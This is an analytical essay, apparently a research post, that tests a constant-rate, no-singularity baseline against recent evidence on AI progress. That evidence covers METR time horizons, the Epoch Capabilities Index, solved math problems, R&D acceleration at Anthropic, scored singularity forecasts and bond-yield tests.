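The biggest difficulty for CRNS is that a jump in level is different from a lasting rise in the growth rate. The tallest Egyptian pyramid was a jump in level, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. A singularity would be closer to the change in superconductors, whose record temperature went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to rising 5.7 degrees a year. AI Impacts found similar changes of pace for airplanes, for land speed records and for books after the invention of printing. But it did not set out to count these changes, so its rate of one jump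 per thousand years is weak evidence of how often they happen.

### Would the trend have survived a different history?

All of these forecasts extrapolate a pattern without explaining it. Armstrong (2012), in *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models*, proposed judging which patterns to trust by imagining plausible changes to history and checking whether the forecast would still match the outcome. A model is suspect if some change would alter the past trend, and so the forecast, but not the real outcome, or if it would alter the outcome but not the trend.

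Armstrong thought Hanson's theory of growth eras was too sensitive to some changes in history and not sensitive enough to others. Better crops, more animals suitable for farming or a different climate could have moved the start of farming by thousands of years, and Hanson's method would then have given a different date for the next era. But it is hard to see why the supply of farm animals should affect when engineers learn to copy a human brain into a computer, which Hanson considers a likely cause of that era. If humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been easier to preserve and scan, and the technology might have arrived much earlier without any change in the history of growth. Kurzweil's model failed Armstrong's test for similar reasons, but Moore's law passed, because he could not think of a modest change that would clearly have broken it. It had already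 survived several changes in technology and in what people used computers for.

One reader of the post pointed out that moving the Industrial Revolution to ancient Greece would shorten the farming era from about 12,000 years to 10,000, which might shift Hanson's forecast by only a decade or so. Another thought the comparison mostly reflected sample size, since Moore's law had been through about 25 doublings and Hanson had only four eras. A third accused Armstrong of treating Moore's law too leniently, since an asteroid impact in 1985 would certainly have stopped it. Armstrong replied that Kurzweil's model covers the whole history of life, including its asteroid impacts, so it should be able to withstand another. He said the fair test for Moore's law was an economic crisis, and real ones had barely affected it.

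The test also depends on how much the person applying it knows. Armstrong admits that it is hard to think of a change that would break Moore's law because nobody really knows what causes it. A model can therefore pass because people don't understand the trend it describes, which is not a good reason to trust the model.

Chip density would probably have doubled more and more slowly if chipmakers had made the fairly ordinary choice to keep research at its early-1970s level. Each doubling took about 15% more research than the last, so they would have managed only about ten doublings in the time that 20 actually took, and chips would have become roughly a thousand times denser instead of a million.

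## Is AI progress keeping to its trend?

The best measures of general AI ability cover only a few years, compared with decades for chip density and solar prices, and researchers have already revised them several times. By these measures, AI progress sped up in about 2024 and then followed a steeper but fairly steady trend until mid-2026. In November 2026 the leading score rose well above the middle of that trend, and an outside assessment of Anthropic found its models improving about twice as fast as before. It is less clear how much of this comes from AI doing research and how much from companies spending more.

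### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time. To measure it, METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then runs the model on the same tasks. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A five-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks hard enough to take skilled people five hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

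In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It added that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but it had only six data points for this. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated separate rates for 2024 and 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of the measure that added more long tasks and removed some flawed ones.

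| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | From 2019 | about 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR, January 2026, old tasks | From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, January 2026, new tasks | From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, January 2026, old tasks | From 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
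| METR, January 2026, new tasks | From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |

The new tasks did not change METR's estimate of the long-run doubling time, partly because METR kept the old scores for its three oldest models instead of retesting them. But the new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made a similar change, lowering its forecasters' estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

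The "current rate" has at least two reasonable values. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the new tasks. From there, a forecaster would have expected a horizon of about 19 hours a year later using the trend since 2019, or about 37 hours using the trend since 2023.

It is becoming difficult to check which was right. To measure a horizon of 37 hours, METR needs tasks that take a person a working week or more, and it has to pay people to do them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some models entirely. The measure is therefore weakest for the newest models, where a break in the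 trend would first appear.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI avoids relying on one set of tasks by combining many benchmarks. Its index gives every model an ability θ and every benchmark a difficulty b, and assumes that a model's score on the benchmark is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a says how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their results. The units are arbitrary: Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

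Epoch AI first reported that this index had begun rising faster using data back to December 2021. The best score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after it. A newer Epoch AI analysis, using data from September 2026, starts with GPT-4 in 2023 and separates "reasoning" models from the rest. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. Since then the best score has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The slopes depend on the dates and on how the models are grouped, but the pace roughly doubled in both analyses.

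The trend line for reasoning models fits the data well up to June 2026. It predicts a score of about 168 for 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored 174, which the line does not reach until April 2027. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 within about a week.

This is evidence of a second acceleration, but not strong evidence. Even if the old trend still holds, about one new record in twenty should land at or above the top of the interval. There had been at least one other record since June, GPT-6 Astra's 169, and the chance of seeing such a high score in two records is about one in ten. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, Epoch also recalculates every score when it adds models and benchmarks, which can move earlier scores by a few points. The trend comes from September's version of the index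 and the 174 from November's, so the recalculation could account for part of the six-point gap.

Yearly changes are even less reliable, because a single release can shift them by several points. The record rose by nearly 24 points in the 12 months to 9 November 2026, but by only 21 in the 12 months to 18 November, because Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 raised the starting record. Both figures are well above 14.

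### One line, two lines or a curve

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combination of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, which tests whether models can write working machine-learning code in five attempts. The curves include a straight line, a pair of lines (one for reasoning models and one for other models), a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola.

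Epoch tested the curves by hindcasting. It fitted each one to the early data, measured the error in its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

Two separate lines fitted best on three of the four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single line fitted best, though only about a year of its data came from before reasoning models. On METR's time horizon measure, where a straight line means a constant doubling time, two joined exponentials fitted better than one. But several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate, and the data do not rule out superexponential growth.

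Nagy and colleagues found much the same in a century of information technology, where an exponential that changed rate once usually fit better than a hyperbola. CRNS would need only one correction if progress jumped once in 2024, but if progress is accelerating smoothly, any rate measured today will soon be too low. Some of the fits in Epoch's test started from only four or five points, too few to distinguish a sudden change in rate from a gradual one. Epoch AI also acknowledges that its method for detecting accelerations assumes a single breakpoint, while a real acceleration might be more continuous.

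The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hard on both, and both are well suited to training by trial and error because computers can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers a computer can't check.

### Fitting a singularity to five metrics

Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, shows what happens when someone does want a date. Pedersen fitted the hyperbola

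y = k / (t_s − t) + c

to five measures: scores on the MMLU exam, the number of tokens (pieces of text) a dollar buys, the time between major model releases, the share of code written by GitHub's Copilot, and the number of research papers about "emergent" abilities in AI. Here t_s is the date when the curve becomes infinite. The essay is partly a joke, with a countdown to the millisecond, but it describes the pitfalls of such fits very openly.

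Four of the five measures fit a straight line better than any hyperbola. A hyperbola whose singularity is far away is almost a straight line. Over five years of data, its slope rises by only 11% if the singularity is 100 years after the data begin, but quadruples if it is ten years after. A program that searches for the best-fitting hyperbola on straight data will therefore keep moving the singularity later, until it reaches the latest date the programmer allowed.

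Pedersen solved this by using only measures with a clear best-fitting date. One measure qualified, the count of papers about emergence, and fitting it gave a singularity date of a Tuesday in 2034. No other measure affects that date, so correcting three wrong MMLU scores that a reader had pointed out didn't change it. Copilot didn't qualify because a curve with two adjustable constants fits its two data points perfectly for every possible date.

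Choosing measures this way makes a false alarm likely. Suppose each of five measures has a one-in-five chance of bending upward by accident. The chance that at least one does so is then 67%, and the analyst will report that one. The only one of Pedersen's measures that curves counts researchers' interest in AI, and the essay concludes that people's interest is accelerating while the machines improve steadily. Epoch's results contradict the claim about the machines, but the claim about people is a good warning that a count of papers can grow hyperbolically for a while without any change in the pace of the technology.

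### The same progress on different scales

A steady trend on one scale can accelerate on another. Suppose a model's odds of solving a certain kind of problem triple every six months:

| Months | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of success | 1 to 27 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 3 | Even | 3 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 27 to 1 |
| Success rate | 4% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% |

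The odds grow at a constant rate, but someone who tracks the success rate will see progress speed up during the first year and a half and then level off. The Epoch index tracks the odds, as Elo ratings in chess do, so a steady gain of 14 points a year multiplies a model's odds on any given benchmark by the same factor every year.

A model's time horizon could grow faster and faster even if its underlying skill improves steadily. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may require new skills, such as recovering from mistakes, but a model that can do a year of work can probably do two years of it. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), forecasters strongly disagree about how much of this acceleration to expect, so their predictions differ enormously. An AI able to replace a company's programmers might not even have a finite horizon. If it could handle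 tasks of any length, its horizon would be infinite even though its ability was finite. METR's measure could therefore reach a finite-time singularity without a singularity in technology.

An analyst can turn any steadily rising series into a straight line by choosing the right units. The best safeguard is to choose the scale before seeing the data it will be used to assess. METR was using a logarithmic scale by March 2025, so at least the changes in slope after that did not come from a scale chosen to reveal them.

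### Open problems in mathematics

On one measure, progress is far above its old rate. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and counts how many of the top 100 have been solved. Mathematicians and AI systems solved 32 in the six months to early December 2026, a pace of 64 a year. The previous record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 were solved from 1992 to 2025, or less than one a year. The recently solved problems include the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved working with internal Claude models.

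No plausible error in the count could hide a change of that size. The change also doesn't come mainly from counterexamples, which are sometimes easier to find by brute search. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

This evidence may not be a good measure of the pace of AI. Mentions measure how famous a problem is, which may have little to do with its difficulty or importance. If the ranking relies heavily on recent papers, it may also miss problems that mathematicians solved in the 1990s and then stopped discussing, and so undercount earlier solutions. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) considers an acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to benchmark, and calls counting solutions from existing lists a crude metric. The number of new papers has doubled in some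 areas within a year, but their value is hard to judge.

The count of solved problems also depends on how many are attempted. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, but *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it attempted. The paper very roughly estimates the computing cost of each result at $100 to $1,000. At that price a company can attempt every well-known problem in a few weeks, which no group of mathematicians ever tried. A jump in solutions therefore reflects both better models and many more attempts.

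A steady rise in ability could also have produced the jump. If 100 problems are about equally hard, a model with the odds in the table above solves 4 of them at first, 10 after six months, 25 after a year and 50 after 18 months. Hardly anyone notices the earlier years, when the model solved none of the problems even though its odds were tripling just as fast.

The count will make any future slowdown look bigger than it is. If AI keeps solving 32% of the remaining problems every six months, it will solve 22 in the next half-year, then 15, then 10, without getting any worse. Mathematicians can always pose new problems, but most possible questions would teach nobody anything. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) compares good problems to drinking water, which can run short even in a country surrounded by ocean.

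### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

AI is clearly doing research in mathematics. For a singularity, it matters more whether AI is speeding up research on AI itself, and companies keep most of the relevant figures secret. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, with access to many of these figures. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

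METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Since the comparison period already includes the first year of reasoning models, this acceleration would be in addition to the speed-up in 2024.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which covers about 300 models and adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. An analyst fits one line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. METR obtained a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other versions of the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered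 the ratio to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The case for acceleration is stronger for people who can see unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no lasting change in slope, but that reading is much harder to defend once the internal models are included. Outsiders can't check most of this, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

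METR then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The AI Futures Project used the two figures to estimate that AI makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). One way to get this number is to take 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4 for METR's range of 1.3 to 3, and 1.3 for the all-company figure of 1.4.

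The 1.7 is therefore METR's estimate in another form, not a second measurement. It still surprised the people who calculated it, because less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave a chance of under 4% for a speed-up that large by November. They brought their forecasts forward sharply. The surprise might mean that AI research has sped up much more than expected or that METR's guess is too high, and a forecaster should probably put some weight on both.

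Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold also requires much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research depends on computing power as well as labor. If compute counts for two thirds of research input, as in one of Ho and Whitfill's calculations, labor would have to become nearly five times as productive to speed up research 1.7-fold on the same chips.

Direct estimates of how much AI helps programmers vary so widely that some are consistent with that figure and others rule it out. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who rely on AI were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that even if researchers write much more code, research progress increases much less, because the rest of their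 work becomes the bottleneck. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, making it instant would only double the amount of research they do.

### More spending or AI doing research

The acceleration of 2024 almost certainly did not come from AI doing research. Matheus Popst, commenting on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that the Epoch index sped up at least 18 months before AI could write code well enough to help researchers much. Popst thinks the acceleration came from companies scaling up new training methods from a very low starting point, which would give a temporary boost.

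Suppose training by trial and error uses 1% of a company's training compute, and total training compute grows fourfold a year. If the company also raises that share fivefold a year, trial-and-error training gets 20 times as much compute every year. In less than three years it uses all the training compute, and after that its compute can only grow fourfold a year. An analyst who measured progress during that period would mistake a one-time shift in how compute is used for the current rate. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

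More compute alone is a poor explanation for a doubling of the pace. Suppose that scores on the index rise with the logarithm of effective compute, that compute normally grows fourfold a year, and that software normally becomes three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then normally grows 12-fold a year, and doubling the pace would require it to grow 144-fold (12 × 12). If software kept improving at its old rate, the company's compute would have to grow 48-fold in a year, which is hard to imagine. If compute kept growing fourfold, software efficiency would have to improve 36-fold a year, which is more than three times its normal pace on a logarithmic scale.

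Higher spending could more easily explain the lower estimate. A pace 1.4 times the old one requires effective compute to grow about 32-fold a year, which a company could achieve with the usual software progress and 11 times as much compute. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, so compute growth nearly that fast is at least conceivable. METR, which saw the internal figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Spending on extra staff and extra compute for experiments remains a possible explanation, and the public figures do not separate its effect from AI's contribution.

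Growth in industry totals can also speed up without any company growing faster, because the fastest-growing companies become a larger share of the total. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. If one company grows 3.5-fold every year and another, starting with a ninth of its revenue, grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

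Even if AI accounts for most of Anthropic's speed-up, the faster pace could be temporary if the returns to research, r, are below 1.

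## Comparing dated singularity forecasts with the baseline

Many people who expect AI to break the trend have named a year for it. Others can score those forecasts against a baseline, as long as both include a probability for the same event.

### What a hit or a miss is worth

Suppose a forecaster gives a singularity a 60% chance of arriving within ten years, and the baseline gives it 5%. If it arrives, the odds shift 12 to 1 towards the forecaster, whose probability for that outcome was 12 times the baseline's. If it doesn't, the odds shift only about 2.4 to 1 towards the baseline, because the baseline gave that outcome 95% and the forecaster gave it 40%. Someone who began by trusting the two equally would be 92% confident in the forecaster if the singularity arrived, but only 70% confident in the baseline if it didn't.

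A single missed date is therefore fairly weak evidence against a forecaster who said 60%, because that forecast also gave a 40% chance of a miss. It takes about three such misses to cancel the evidence from one hit. A miss is stronger evidence against a more confident forecaster. If the forecaster had said 95%, the miss would have shifted the odds against the forecast by a factor of 19.

The baseline also needs a probability. The strict CRNS hypothesis gives a singularity zero probability, so a single one would refute it. A softer version puts the probability at 5% per decade, which has some historical support. Hanson's record of two jumps in about 26 doublings of output works out to 4% or 5% per decade at the present growth rate.

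Forecasters often respond to a missed date by naming a later one, which isn't necessarily dishonest. Someone who believes that a singularity is equally likely in every year, with a 60% chance in any ten, will always forecast "60% within ten years". But each miss is still evidence against that belief, and the effects multiply. Such a forecaster gave only a 6% chance to three decades in a row without a singularity, while the baseline gave 86%, so three such decades multiply the odds in favour of the baseline by about 13. To count the earlier misses, a judge has to record the probability that the forecaster first gave for a fixed year, instead of following the latest "expected date".

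### Dates that have come and gone

I. J. Good, who first described an intelligence explosion, wrote that people would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the 20th century. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, quoted this and also mentioned a complaint by the writer Charles Platt, that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things within thirty years for the past thirty years. To avoid doing the same, Vinge gave fixed dates and said it would be surprising if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. (The abstract is less careful. It promises the technological means "within thirty years", which ran out in 2023.)

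AI systems now outdo nearly everyone at mathematics, but they don't yet surpass people at everything, so Vinge's event has probably not happened. Vinge gave no probability. If "surprised" means a 5% chance on each side of the window, with the remaining 90% spread evenly over the 26 years inside it, his forecast implied a 19% chance that the event would not happen by the end of 2026. A baseline that gives the event a 5% chance per decade implied 84%. The record so far therefore favors the baseline by about 4.5 to 1. If the event happens in the last four years of the window, the full record will instead favor Vinge's forecast by about 8 to 1.

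Vinge also described what people should see if no singularity was coming, which few forecasters do. In that case, he expected computer hardware to start leveling off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further. The machines would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up". Hardware did not level off, and AI now does a good deal of technical work. This is only weak evidence for Vinge's forecast, since steady progress at the old rate would also have brought better chips and more automation. One of Vinge's signs of an approaching singularity, machines taking over higher and higher levels of work, is weak evidence for the same reason.

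Yudkowsky set 2005 and 2010 as targets in "The Plan to Singularity", and wrote that 2010 was "not the most likely date". Missing these targets shows that the plan didn't succeed, not that he misjudged when AI would come, so they don't belong on a list of failed predictions.

The plan's date for nanotechnology is a real forecast, and it did badly. Yudkowsky's 95% range ran from 2002 to 2020, which left a 2.5% chance of a later date if the other 5% was split evenly. No singularity intervened, and the technology still doesn't exist. A rival forecast that gave a 50% chance to a date after 2020 would have gained on his by a factor of 20, which is more than Vinge's forecast has lost so far. Yudkowsky was forecasting ordinary progress at the current rate, so people who assume no singularity can also name dates that are much too early. He also got the order wrong, since AI is now far ahead of nanotechnology.

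Kurzweil's two dates are still in the future. He expects a computer to pass a demanding Turing test in 2029, meaning that judges who exchange text messages with a person and a machine can't tell which is which. He has a $20,000 bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. He expects the singularity in 2045, when the machine intelligence created in one year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was in 2005. Winning the bet would be little evidence for the 2045 forecast, because a computer could pass the test without technology speeding up at all.

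Kurzweil has kept both dates for about twenty years, which makes his forecasts easier to score than those of people who keep changing their dates. But a steady date isn't necessarily accurate. Estimates of von Foerster's 2026 date barely changed over a thousand years of population data, yet the population still stopped following the curve.

### Forecasts made in 2026

Three forecasts from 2026 seem to disagree by more than twenty years. The AI Futures Project published one in November. Ege Erdil gave another later that month, in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published. The Forecasting Research Institute published the third in June, after polling a panel of experts and superforecasters in April and May.

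| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
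| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens this century |

Part of the gap exists because the forecasts are about different events. An AI could replace researchers, who work on computers and can often check their results quickly, years before it could outdo good professionals in every office job. Full automation would presumably include physical work as well. The forecasts were also made at different times. The panel answered before most of AI's famous results in mathematics, and the AI Futures Project brought its own dates forward in November, mainly because of the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. Before that, even the project's author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that AI would replace the best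 researchers before 2029.

Some real disagreement remains. To compare the forecasts, we can assume that the AI Futures Project and Erdil are both talking about AI that is better than top experts. The middle of the Project's range gives a 50% chance of such an AI before 2028, while Erdil's forecast implies at most 20%. If it arrives by the end of 2027, the odds shift towards the Project's forecast by a factor of at least 2.5. If it doesn't, they shift towards Erdil's by a factor of between 1.6 and 2, so one year without such an AI would not settle much.

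None of these milestones would refute the CRNS hypothesis by itself. AI could outperform experts through steady progress, and a date of 2050 is compatible with no singularity. If the returns to research are close to 1, even AI that replaces researchers might only keep progress going at its present rate. The most useful forecasts for testing the baseline are about the pace of progress. METR's survey question on whether effective compute would start to grow three times as fast by 2029 is one of the few directly about that pace.

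### When rival theories predict the same data

Scoring theories against each other only works if they predict different things. In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed deeply about how a singularity would unfold, but they spent hours looking for something to bet on and found very little.

Christiano expected a smooth acceleration. In his view, before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, companies will already be earning a lot of money from a slightly worse one that can do most of the same things. World output should therefore double within four years before it ever doubles within one. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until a superhuman AI suddenly ended the world. He thought regulation and slow adoption would keep earlier systems from changing the economy much, and that the crucial system might be a prototype not yet on sale.

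Yudkowsky's main evidence that small improvements can have sudden effects was human evolution. Humans have reached the Moon, while chimpanzees, whose brains are built much like ours, can't get even a tenth of the way. He also gave the example of a nuclear reactor, where a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 rounds if each releases an average of 0.999 new ones, but grow to about 22 billion if each releases 1.001. Christiano replied that AI will overtake human researchers when it is roughly as productive as they are, so progress should be about as fast at that moment as it was just before. The pace could then double in a year, again in six months, and so on, which would be very fast but would give some warning.

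The reactor example shows that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect, but not that AI research works this way. The chimpanzee example is better because it involves intelligence. But evolution didn't select for the ability to build spacecraft, whereas companies are trying hard to make every version of their AI useful.

Both Christiano and Yudkowsky were inclined to extrapolate existing trends for the years before the break. Christiano complained that AI surprising people during those years can't count as evidence for a theory that predicts nothing unusual until the end. Yudkowsky thought that smooth trends left out what mattered, since people had not been able to predict what GPT-3 could do from the steady fall in language models' prediction errors.

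Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found one disagreement, on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the probability at 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as 16%. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A comment on Christiano's post reports that a prediction market on the question resolved yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

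The result shifts the odds 2 to 1 towards Yudkowsky, or one "bit" in the units Christiano used. A failure would have shifted them only about 1.1 to 1 towards Christiano, or an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky also thought the event was unlikely, but gained credit for giving it a higher probability than Christiano did. It would take three or four wins of this size to match the 12-to-1 hit in the earlier example.

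The bet may also have had little to do with their main disagreement. Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise the chance of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, but also that the bet mostly tested an intuition about an unfamiliar field, with almost no trend to extrapolate. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that even the medals were uninformative about AI progress. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved.

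The same difficulty affects the baseline. A doubling of world output in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so ordinary growth is good evidence that Christiano's acceleration hasn't reached the economy yet. It is very poor evidence against Yudkowsky's sudden break. Suppose a theory gives such a break a 5% chance each year and otherwise predicts normal growth. One normal year favors a baseline that expects no break by only 1.05 to 1, and ten normal years favor it by 1.7 to 1. Measuring whether AI speeds up its own development is a better test, because it tests for the cause of the break rather than its later effect on growth.

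### A test based on interest rates

Financial markets may offer another way around the problem, because the price of a long-term bond depends on what investors expect decades from now. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposed using real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) to find out whether investors expect AI to transform the world, either by raising world economic growth above 30% a year or by causing human extinction.

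Both should raise real interest rates. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. When fewer people want to save, borrowers have to pay more. The simplest version of the theory, known as the Ramsey rule, is

real interest rate = ρ + γ·g

Here g is the expected growth rate of consumption, ρ measures how impatient people are (including any yearly risk of death), and γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds one percentage point to the interest rate. Share prices are a less useful guide, because rapid growth might raise them while a risk of extinction would lower them.

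Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1, and consumption grows by 2% a year for the next ten years. Investors are uncertain whether growth will then stay at 2% or jump to 30%. The table shows what a 30-year inflation-protected bond should yield under the rule.

| Chance of the jump to 30% growth | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| Certain | 21.7% |

A 50% chance of explosive growth adds only 2.3 percentage points to a bond's yield. In a boom, people would be so rich that the bond's fixed payment would hardly matter to them, so its price depends almost entirely on scenarios without a boom. The test is therefore much better at detecting when investors are nearly certain of a boom than when they consider one a serious possibility.

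Chow and colleagues supported the link between growth and interest rates with data on inflation-protected bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When real yields were higher, growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years tended to be faster. They found similar results using professional forecasts of inflation in 89 countries. They acknowledge that the bond data show only a correlation and that the observations overlap. The data also come from economies growing at ordinary rates, so applying the result to growth of 30% is a large extrapolation.

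In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. The test measures investors' beliefs, so its accuracy depends on how good their judgment is.

The most serious objection is that good news about AI might lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, whose model allows for differences between households. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. If most of the gains go to people who own risky assets, other people may expect little extra income and keep buying safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025)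 objected that economic growth can take different forms. If growth mainly brought new kinds of goods, for instance, an extra dollar might stay valuable even to rich people, giving them more reason to save.

There is some evidence for a fall. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined American bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

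On the simple theory, this would mean that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth in consumption, or less risk of an extreme outcome such as extinction. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, including Maresca's and the possibility that AI improves the government's finances and so makes its bonds safer. They don't think they can tell from their data which explanation is right. If nobody knows which way AI news moves interest rates, a low rate isn't clear evidence that investors expect no singularity.

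Real yields are now unusually high. In an interview recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the American 30-year real yield at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). By 24 September it was about 2.95% (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026). The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026) and slightly higher four days later (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

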